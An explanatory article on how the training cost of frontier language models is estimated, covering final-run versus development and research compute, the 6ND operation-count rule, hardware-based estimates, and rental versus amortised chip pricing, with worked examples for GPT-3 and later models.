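# Estimating the training cost of frontier language models, including hyperparameter search and other experiments

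## What a training cost figure includes and leaves out

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. To make one, a company runs an enormous quantity of text through specialised chips for weeks or months, and the chip time is expensive. People usually put the cost of training GPT-3, the largest such model when OpenAI published it in May 2020, at $4.6 million. Chuan Li estimated this figure in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an article for the cloud company Lambda, by multiplying the chip time the model would need by a low rental price.

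Li gave the $4.6 million as the cost of "a single training run". That leaves out the other models OpenAI trained first to settle GPT-3's design and settings, the seven smaller versions of GPT-3, salaries, the work of gathering text, and the machines that later ran the model for customers. The total cost of GPT-3 depends on which of these are counted. The same is true of every later model, and the sums are larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but that figure covers data and specialised labour as well as computing, so it isn't directly comparable with Li's.

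### Making a language model

A language model is built around a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers.

The network processes tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. OpenAI's price list for GPT-3 equated 2 million tokens with about 3,000 pages, or around 1.5 million words, according to TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy* (2020). At that rate, the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's training are roughly 225 billion words.

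Most of the computing goes into pretraining. The network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token. After processing a large batch of text this way, the software adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Li gives a batch size of 3.2 million tokens for the largest GPT-3 model, so training on 300 billion tokens takes roughly 94,000 rounds, each updating all 175 billion parameters.

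After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. They may give it examples of good answers, or set it tasks, score its attempts and reinforce whatever scores well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive, and finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used.

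A training run is one execution of this procedure with a particular network, data and settings. It may take minutes on one chip or months on tens of thousands.

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training starts and that the model does not learn from the data. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each correction. If it is too high, the corrections overshoot and the error may stop falling or even rise sharply; if it is too low, training is slow and wastes chip time. The right value also depends on the model. Li reports a learning rate of 0.0006 for the smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters, and 0.00006 for the largest. Developers cannot work out the right value from the training text beforehand, so they have to try several or use a rule that somebody derived by trying several. Each try is a training run that costs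 money. Batch size, the number of layers and the width of each layer are also hyperparameters, and searching for good values of all of them is called tuning.

### Three scopes of cost

Researchers call all this computing work "compute" and measure it in money or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Compute costs have three possible scopes, each including the one before.

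The narrowest cost figures cover only the final training run, meaning the pretraining and post-training that directly produced the released model. Li's $4.6 million figure has this scope. So do the research group Epoch AI's training cost estimates for OpenAI's models of 2024 and early 2025, which leave out the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run.

Development cost adds the cost of all other computing the company did for the same model: tuning, experiments with different data or designs, failed runs, and tests of the finished product.

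Research compute is a still broader measure that covers everything a company spends on computing for research and development in some period, usually a year, across all its models and projects. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write that besides final runs, this money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of which ideas work, and whole models that are never released. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about a tenth of that going to the final runs of released models.

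Readers can't tell what a cost figure includes from the word "training" in a news report. Investor documents that reached the press showed OpenAI spending $3 billion on "training" compute in 2024, with a separate and smaller line for research. The $3 billion is around six times what Epoch AI estimates the final training runs cost. Epoch does not know how OpenAI divides training from research, so it adds the two lines together. Press reports also said that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which Epoch treats as the company's research compute spending for the year. Dividing that figure by the number of Claude models released in 2025 would not give the cost of a training run.

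### Staff, data and serving users

Apart from research compute, staff are the largest item that published training costs tend to omit. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest attempt to include them, estimating the whole development cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Researchers, engineers and managers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total when their shares in the company were counted, and about a fifth to a third when they were not. With shares counted, adding staff to a development cost that covers only hardware and energy multiplies it by 1.4 to 2. These numbers are rough, because Cottier and colleagues started from the lists of contributors in each model's paper and assumed, for most of them, that a contributor had spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the project.

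The total still excludes the cost of acquiring data. Developers have to collect, clean and deduplicate text, and they pay people to write or label examples for post-training. Some of this spending goes to wages at other firms and some to licence fees, and outsiders can see little of either.

Serving users consumes compute, but not for research. Running a finished model to answer users' questions is called inference. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as people use the model, and its cost grows with the number of users. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, the three companies for which it could find enough information. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, published detailed accounts when they listed on the stock exchange in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they rest on press reports of the company's own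 projections.

| Spending, $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | counted with staff | 86 | 48 |

Research compute is the largest expense for all three companies, at 42% to 59% of spending. The share spent on serving users varies much more, from 3% at Z.ai to 28% at Anthropic. A company's total compute bill is therefore a poor guide to its research spending unless one knows how heavily its products are used. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, including the cost of serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

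### The development multiplier

Of the three scopes, outsiders can estimate the final run most easily, since developers often publish a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. They publish much less about experiments. The usual way round this is to estimate the final run and scale it up. Ben Cottier writes a project's compute budget as

B = K × C_final

where C_final is the compute cost of the final training run, B is the total compute cost of developing the model, and K is the development multiplier. If K is 1, the company got everything right first time and tested nothing. If K is 2, every dollar in the final run had another dollar of experiments, failures and tests beside it. Cottier and colleagues use a multiplier of this kind for their four models, with a median of 2.2 and a 90% range from 1.2 to 4. At the bottom of that range the final run is 83% of the development compute,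 and at the top it is 25%.

An invented example shows how far apart the scopes can be. Suppose a company releases one model this year and its compute bills look like this:

| Item | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the released model | 40 |
| Post-training it | 10 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 10 |
| Other experiments, on data and design | 25 |
| A large run that engineers abandoned halfway | 10 |
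| Testing | 5 |
| Other models and general research | 300 |

Suppose a model's final training run cost $50 million, developing the model cost $100 million in total, and the company's research compute for the year cost $400 million. Each figure is correct for a different purpose. A rival that already had the full recipe could repeat the run for about $50 million. A team with similar skills that had to find the recipe itself should budget closer to $100 million. An investor who wants to know what it takes to stay in the business needs the $400 million figure. K is the development cost divided by the cost of the final run, so here it is 2. Using the $400 million instead would give 8 and overstate K, because most of that money went to things other than this model. Some of the company's general research will also have helped this model, and no accounting rule fixes how much of it to charge to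 the model.

Published multipliers also follow different conventions, and the differences are large enough to matter. Some count only the extra. TechTalks quotes an unnamed expert who put the trial and error behind GPT-3 at between 1.5 and five times the cost of training the final model, and the article works out a total of $11.5 million to $27.6 million. Those totals come from adding the trial and error to the $4.6 million, so in the terms of Cottier's formula K runs from 2.5 to 6. Someone who took 1.5 and 5 for K itself would get $6.9 million to $23 million. (Researchers disagree about what K really was for GPT-3.)

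Sources also differ on whether post-training is part of the final run. Denain and Wu include it, as does the example above. Cottier and colleagues list fine-tuning, a form of post-training, among the costs additional to the final run. Moving the invented company's $10 million of post-training out of the final run raises K from 2 to 2.5 without changing the company's total spending.

K here is a ratio of money, which can differ from the ratio of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers look for faults. If the invented company's experiments got half as many operations per dollar as its final run, K would be 2 in money but only 1.5 in operations.

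Tuning is only one part of K. The common warning that trial and error and hyperparameter tuning would raise GPT-3's $4.6 million several-fold doesn't separate the two, so readers can easily attribute the whole gap to tuning. In the invented example, tuning takes $10 million of the $50 million spent outside the final run, so finding perfect settings for free would lower K only from 2 to 1.8. Hardly tuning the largest model would not by itself bring K near 1, because the developer would still have to pay for the abandoned run, the experiments on data and design, and the testing.

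## Counting the arithmetic operations in a training run

An estimate of C_final begins with the amount of arithmetic in the final training run. For a language model, a simple rule gives this from two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

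### Where the six comes from

A layer in which each of 1,000 units passes a number to each of 1,000 others has a million connections, each with its own weight. To process one token, the chip multiplies each number by the weight of the connection it travels along, then adds the result to a running total at the receiving unit. That is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or two million operations in all. Since nearly all of a network's parameters are weights, the forward pass, which takes one token through the whole network to a prediction, requires about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters.

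The training software then computes how to change each weight. It starts from the error in the prediction and goes back through the layers, doing two calculations at each one. The first finds how much the error would change if each weight changed, which is used to correct the weights. The second finds how much the error would change if each number entering the layer changed, which is used in the calculations for the layer before. Over all the layers, each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so this backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. Together the two passes take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

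Updating the weights adds almost nothing to the operation count. It happens once per batch and takes perhaps one or two dozen operations per parameter, while the forward and backward passes over the 3.2 million tokens in a full GPT-3 batch take about 19 million operations per parameter.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, use this reasoning to compare their models with earlier ones from Google (BERT and T5) and Facebook (RoBERTa). Some of their results are:

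| Model | Parameters, billion | Tokens processed, billion | Operations per parameter per token | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 0.355 | 250 | 6 | 5.33 × 10^20 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.355 | 2,000 | 6 | 4.26 × 10^21 |
| T5-11B | 11 | 1,000 | 3 | 3.30 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 13B | 12.85 | 300 | 6 | 2.31 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 175B | 174.6 | 300 | 6 | 3.14 × 10^23 |

The GPT-3 figure is 3.14 rather than 3.15 because the exact parameter count is 174.6 billion. BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large are the same size, but RoBERTa-Large processed eight times as many tokens, so it took eight times the compute. T5 has a 3 in the fourth column because only half its parameters are used for any given token. One half of the network processes the input and the other half generates the output.

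The same paper gives GPT-3's total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

Sources count operations differently. Some treat a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, counts them as two, to match the way chip speeds are usually reported. D is the number of tokens processed, not the size of the text collection, so a model that goes through its text twice has every token counted twice. GPT-3's training, by contrast, used only 40% of the filtered web documents that OpenAI had prepared.

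### Where the rule needs correcting

The rule covers only arithmetic that involves weights. Language models also have a step called attention, which compares each token with earlier tokens in the context (the text the model processes at once) and mixes in information from them. Part of that step multiplies the numbers representing tokens by one another, without using weights, and this work grows with the length of the context, which was 2,048 tokens in GPT-3's training. Brown and colleagues ignore attention, which they say typically takes less than 10% of the compute in the models they compare.

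For GPT-3 the share is even smaller, at under 3%. With its dimensions (96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide), Epoch AI's formula for attention layers gives about 10 billion extra operations per token in the forward pass, compared with 350 billion for the weights. OpenAI used sparse attention in alternate layers to save compute, but according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), such savings are negligible in models with more than 100 billion parameters because other layers account for most of the computation.

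The 6ND rule gives too low a count for a model trained heavily on long documents. By the same formula, a network of GPT-3's shape would do as much attention arithmetic as weight arithmetic at a context of about 74,000 tokens, so the rule would miss half the total. The formula somewhat overstates the problem, since tokens attend only to earlier ones and good software can skip the arithmetic for later ones. Many developers also do most of their pretraining on shorter contexts and lengthen them near the end, which makes the undercount smaller.

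Mixture-of-experts models can lead to an overestimate instead. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N must be the number of active parameters. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token. Training it takes about as many operations as training an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model on the same text, so using 400 billion for N would overstate the compute eightfold. This mistake is easy to make because the total is usually the most prominently reported figure.

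Whether to count recomputation depends on how training compute is defined. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard many of them and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds another forward pass, which raises the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. The extra work takes chip time but doesn't train the model any further, so the usual convention is to leave it out of training compute.

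Operations are harder to count for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from text it writes itself. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or 2N operations, and training on it takes the usual 6N. A developer who trains once on everything the model writes therefore uses 8N operations per token. Often, though, the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains on only some of them. If the model writes ten attempts of equal length and the developer keeps two, the model writes five tokens for every one it trains on, so each token trained on takes 5 × 2N + 6N = 16N operations. If a second model scores the attempts, its forward passes add to this total.

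Outsiders rarely have the numbers for this calculation. Epoch AI's database lists fine-tuning compute for only 260 of its 3,731 models. Many of the others had no fine-tuning stage, but the missing data matters more now that developers increasingly rely on post-training to improve their models.

### Counting from chips and time

Compute can also come from the hardware side:

C = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

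Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed which goes into useful model arithmetic, typically 30–50% in large runs according to Epoch AI. The documentation works through the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that generates images. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for one Nvidia V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that does most AI training. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is

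2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

For a model with good documentation, both methods are available. Epoch AI has done this for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023:

| Method | Inputs | Result, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | 1,720,320 GPU-hours, 312 trillion operations per second, 40% utilisation | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| 6ND | 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 |

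The results differ by 9%, but they would match if utilisation were 43.5% rather than the assumed 40%. Because utilisation is often a guess, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

The two methods should agree if the chip time covers only one run and the utilisation figure excludes recomputation. Meta reported 3.3 million GPU-hours for Llama 2, but that total includes the smaller models in the family, and using it for the 70-billion-parameter model would almost double the estimate. Chip time may also include crashed runs and restarts. Epoch AI's database lists utilisation with and without recomputation in separate columns. With full recomputation the two figures differ by a third, so the hardware estimate can be a third too high if a developer's published utilisation includes recomputation.

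Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so peak speed also depends on the precision used in training. MedBERT, a small medical model, was trained for one week on a single V100. The MedBERT paper does not report how precise the numbers were or whether training used the chip's specialised arithmetic circuits. Epoch AI estimates that this uncertainty alone could change the estimated number of operations by a factor of four.

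The hardware method has an advantage for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, because chip time includes the time spent generating attempts, even when the number of tokens generated is unpublished. The estimate still has to allow for the different utilisation of chips during text generation.

### Models with no published size or data

Developers have published neither N nor D for GPT-4 or most of the leading models since, so estimates rely on whatever information about the hardware has become public. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. At 30–50% utilisation, the training run would have taken between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 operations,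 or roughly 60 to 110 times as many as for GPT-3.

The same approach gives a rough check on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the model took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train. If 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each peaked at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and utilisation was 40%, they would need about 109 days to do that much arithmetic. With 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the peak speed would double and the time would fall to about 54 days. Both are plausible lengths for a training run, so the estimate is consistent with the chip count, but the chip count can't confirm it without a published duration.

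When there are no clues about the hardware, a model's test results may help to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) from models whose training compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of a model from its score. It checks the curves by holding back some of the scores and seeing whether the fitted values remain reasonable. It also combines the estimate with anything it knows about the developer's supply of chips.

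Epoch AI has also used scores to decide which models to examine. When it searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it looked for any that did at least as well as the weakest of three models it knew to be above that level: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra.

The weakness of the benchmark method is that it assumes a given amount of compute produces about the same performance for every developer. A developer with better data or training methods can get a high score with less compute, and the method will then overestimate the compute used. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also warns against using these estimates to study how performance depends on compute, since they already assume a relationship between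 the two.

Extrapolating from a company's previous model is also risky. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The error in all these estimates can be very large. Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels, and each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | True value within | Typical basis |
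|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | published figures, or only a utilisation to guess |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | some further detail missing, as with MedBERT |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | credible ranges for training time and hardware, as with GPT-4 |

A factor of 31 either way makes the top of the range nearly 1,000 times the bottom, and a cost estimate based on the figure carries all of that uncertainty. The labels are coarse, however, and known facts about a model can narrow its range. For GPT-4, 31 times a central estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 operations would be almost 8 × 10^26. But 25,000 A100s running at peak speed for 100 days could perform at most 6.7 × 10^25. If the leaked chip count and duration are right, most of the upper part of the range is impossible.

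On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data reported that Epoch AI's database contained 1,102 "notable" models, for example ones that set a new state of the art or came into wide use. About half had no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate, about 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, and the top seven models all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. A model trained with more compute could be missing from this ranking because it has no estimate.

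### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Two days later Anthropic released some information about the training compute of its Claude models, which it had kept secret. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. This figure is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and is also a threshold in some proposed and existing rules on AI.

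backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later confirmed that the limit includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This matters because a limit on pretraining alone would have left room for a large uncounted stage.

"Most" allows exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models are the most likely ones. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the size of AI models, replied to backslashN that the wording is consistent with a higher figure for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably under the limit, and possibly Opus 5.0, but all these are guesses from outside the company.

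The models that may lie above it have no agreed figure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes a speculation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10^27 operations, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. The disclosure doesn't rule that out, but it is a reason for caution about estimating from overall supply, because a company can own a great many chips and use only a small part of their time for any one final run.

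Nesov's own revision shows how an estimate for a closed model can go wrong. The earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was 3 × 10^26 operations. It assumed about 650 billion active parameters, a size Nesov had chosen partly so that Anthropic's prices would give a realistic profit margin, and 120 training tokens for each of those parameters. The 6ND rule then gives

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10^26.

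After the disclosure Nesov lowered the size to about 450 billion active parameters and the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3 × 10^25.

The second figure is about a quarter of the first. Neither change looks large, but the parameter count enters this kind of estimate twice, as N and in D, so an error in it has a squared effect on the compute. To keep the smaller model consistent with Anthropic's prices, Nesov also had to assume that chips run less efficiently when serving it to customers. With adjustments like this, a range of quite different models fits the same public evidence.

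IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that McCandlish credits much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and not just to more compute. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but concedes that he can't see their data. If he is right, benchmark comparisons will tend to overestimate the training compute of Claude models as a group, and averaging several such estimates would not remove this shared error.

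A public estimate for a recent Claude model needs checking against the 10^26 limit before it is used to calculate cost. If the model is under that limit, an estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations implies a cost at least three times too high. Estimates for other closed models should not all be cut by the same factor, because Anthropic's statement concerns its own models. For GPT-6 Astra, there is some evidence for a figure close to 10^27, since a chip count from OpenAI is consistent with it.

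## Converting operations into chip time and money

An operation count becomes a cost in two steps. Dividing it by the speed at which chips actually work gives the chip time in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and multiplying the chip time by an hourly price gives the money:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in operations per second, so the factor of 3,600 converts the answer to hours. The number of chips doesn't appear in the formula because a thousand chips working for a day cost the same as one chip working for a thousand days. For GPT-3, the operation count is well established, and Nvidia publishes the peak speed of its chips. Estimates of the cost of the final run still range from about $1 million to $12 million, mostly because they are based on different prices per chip-hour.

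### Lambda's $4.6 million

Lambda sells computing time on GPUs. Li priced GPT-3 at the company's own rate of $1.50 an hour for a V100, the chip OpenAI had used, and assumed a speed of 28 trillion operations per second:

3.14 × 10^23 / (28 × 10^12 × 3,600) = 3.1 million chip-hours, or 355 years on one V100

3.1 million chip-hours × $1.50 = $4.7 million

Li rounds this down to $4.6 million. A single V100 could not have trained GPT-3, because the model's parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the largest memory on any one GPU was then 48 gigabytes. OpenAI spread the model over many chips. At Li's assumed speed, 10,000 V100s would need 13 days.

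Li's figure of 28 trillion operations per second is a utilisation of 25% against the V100's peak of 112 trillion, although the calculation seems to include no utilisation because Li calls 28 trillion the chip's theoretical speed. Li reached it by doubling the chip's speed for 32-bit numbers to get a speed for 16-bit ones. The V100 also has special circuits for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's training, and with those it peaks at 112 trillion or 125 trillion operations per second, depending on the version. Li knew of these circuits but doubted that real training would get the full benefit.

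The guess of 28 trillion operations per second was close. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), a report by Ben Cottier, compares it with the 25 trillion that a later paper gave for OpenAI's actual run. Using the lower figure raises the estimated cost to only $5.2 million.

### The same run at 2026 prices

Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, GPT-3's operations would take

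3.14 × 10^23 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) = 220,000 chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, the price that the Chinese developer DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip in its own estimate, that chip time would cost $440,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October 2026, which raises the cost to about $604,000. An hour on an H100 then cost 1.8 times what Lambda had charged for an hour on a V100, but at these speeds the H100 does 14 times as much work in that hour, so the bill is nearly eight times smaller.

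Other prices for the same chip in the same month differed widely from $2.74. EconoTimes reported a median advertised price of $3.53 across 36 listings. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) found rates from $1.49 to $6.98, including $5.97 at Amazon for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance.

Posted prices are also a poor guide to what large customers pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most renting happens under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and that providers only occasionally change their posted on-demand rates. SemiAnalysis' index, built from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, put a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Leading AI developers mostly sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at once,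 so even this index may not reflect their terms.

Repeating GPT-3's final run in October 2026, with every setting already known, would have cost $604,000. OpenAI can't have paid that, because the H100 did not exist in 2020. The $4.6 million isn't OpenAI's bill either, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, and Lambda's price list is unrelated to what the two companies agreed.

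Matching GPT-3's performance without copying its design would cost even less. Cottier used a scaling law (a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute) to find the cheapest design with GPT-3's predicted error. That design has about 15 billion parameters, trains on about 1.2 trillion tokens, and needs a third of GPT-3's operations. At $2.74 an hour, training it would cost roughly $200,000.

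### Why one run has three published costs

Cottier has estimated the cost of GPT-3's final run more than once, with very different results. In 2022 the answer was $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. A few months later, in the report for Epoch AI, it was $1.1 million. Splitting the estimates into chip time and price shows where they part:

| Estimate | Utilisation | V100-hours, million | Price per hour | Cost, $ million |
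|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, 2022 | 21% | 3.3 | about $3.60 | 12 |
| Li | 25% | 3.1 | $1.50 | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 35% | 2.2 | $0.52 | 1.1 |

The chip time differs by a factor of 1.5 and the price by a factor of seven. The $3.60 is an unpublished figure, calculated by dividing $12 million by the chip time at 21% utilisation, the utilisation Cottier gives for GPT-3. In 2022, Cottier started with a cloud company's on-demand price, the rate for renting by the hour with no commitment, and then applied any discount that seemed justified. A price as high as $3.60 suggests little or no discount. Cottier also assumed that owning the hardware costs 70% less than renting it on demand, so treating OpenAI as an owner would have cut the estimate from $12 million to $3.6 million.

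The $0.52 is the purchase price of a V100, about $9,000, divided by the number of hours in two years. The calculation leaves out electricity, the rest of the server and profit, and it assumes that the chip runs constantly until its owner replaces it after two years.

The $12 million is roughly what an outside customer would have paid to rent the chips by the hour, and the $1.1 million is the share of the chips' purchase price that the run used up. OpenAI's real cost probably lay between the two. In the 2023 report, Cottier compared the calculated costs with other people's estimates, and his best guess was twice the calculated figure, or $2.2 million for GPT-3.

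### Charging a run for hardware its developer owns

Cottier and colleagues (2024) work out the ownership approach in more detail. They estimate the hardware's value when training began, then charge the run for the value the hardware lost during training. Their amortised cost also includes electricity.

The loss of value comes from competition with newer chips. The amount of computing that a dollar of new GPU buys has been growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38. The paper assumes that old hardware loses value at the same rate, so that after a year it is worth 72% of what it cost. At any given moment the hardware is losing value at a rate of 0.14 × ln 10, or 32%, of its current worth per year. (The loss over a full year comes to only 28% because the value it applies to keeps shrinking.)

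With the prices in the paper, a V100 in GPT-3's training works out as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one V100 in 2018 | | $11,458 |
| Add its share of the server | × 1.69 | $19,400 |
| Add networking between servers | × 1.23 | $23,800 |
| Value 20 months later, when training began | × 0.58 | $13,900 |
| Value lost per hour | × 0.322 / 8,760 | $0.51 |

The 20 months follow from the paper's rules of thumb that buyers receive a chip 90 days after it goes on sale and that training ends 60 days before publication. The 1.23 is the paper's 23% networking overhead, which is based on a reference design for a large H100 cluster. The equipment connecting the servers makes up about 19% of that cluster's total cost, and 1 / (1 − 0.19) is about 1.23. Another expert told Cottier and colleagues that the share was 10% to 20% for clusters of A100s, and they say they are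 quite uncertain whether the overhead is the same for Google's chips.

At $0.51 each, Li's 3.1 million chip-hours come to $1.6 million for hardware. GPT-3's training used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, which at $0.13 per kilowatt-hour adds $167,000, according to Epoch AI. The total is just under $1.8 million, compared with $4.7 million for the same chip time at Lambda's price.

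Across the leading models in the 2024 paper, cost estimates based on rental prices are about twice the amortised cost on average. A cloud company's prices have to cover its buildings, staff, maintenance, loans and the hours when nobody rents its chips, and still leave a profit. That profit can be large. In August 2022 Google's cloud business offered 55% off the on-demand price of its own AI chips to customers who committed for three years, presumably without losing money. The twofold gap remained even though Cottier and colleagues used discounted three-year prices where they could.

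They prefer the amortised figure for leading models, because the developers usually own their chips or have private deals. But the amortised figure leaves out data centre buildings, maintenance and the interest on loans, which owners have to pay for too, and it charges no model for the time when chips stand idle. It is probably too low. The paper could compare its estimates with reported costs for only two models, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and Meta's OPT-175B:

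| Final run | Cost from developers' reports | Rental estimate | Amortised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The training log for OPT-175B gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour. The BLOOM figure is less direct. It is 37% of a grant of about 3 million euros, because the final run used 37% of the project's energy. The amortised estimate is too low for both models, and the rental estimate is also too low for OPT-175B. These are only two models, but neither supports treating the amortised figure as what a developer pays.

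SemiAnalysis reports that in 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. At a loss of 28% a year, the chips would have halved in value in about two years. If hardware keeps its value, a run uses up less of that value and its amortised cost falls, but the owner forgoes more rental income by training on the chips. In a shortage, the rental price is therefore the better measure of what a run costs its developer, even one that owns all its hardware.

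Reasonable changes to the depreciation rate have little effect on the cost estimates. Lowering it from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year cuts the estimates by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 adds 10%. With faster depreciation, a run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but the hardware is worth less when the run begins, so the two effects partly cancel.

Both measures differ from the purchase price of the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost of the final training run was $40 million. After the run, the hardware retained most of the other $760 million in value and could be used for other work. News reports of an $800 million cluster and a $40 million training run can therefore both be right.

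### Hardware, energy and staff

The same paper divides the amortised cost into components, for final runs alone and for the whole development of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra:

| Component | Final run, average of leading models | Whole development, range of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| All hardware | 90% | 47–64% |
| of which server parts other than AI chips | 29% | 15–22% |
| of which networking between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
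| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Staff, including company shares | not counted | 29–49% |

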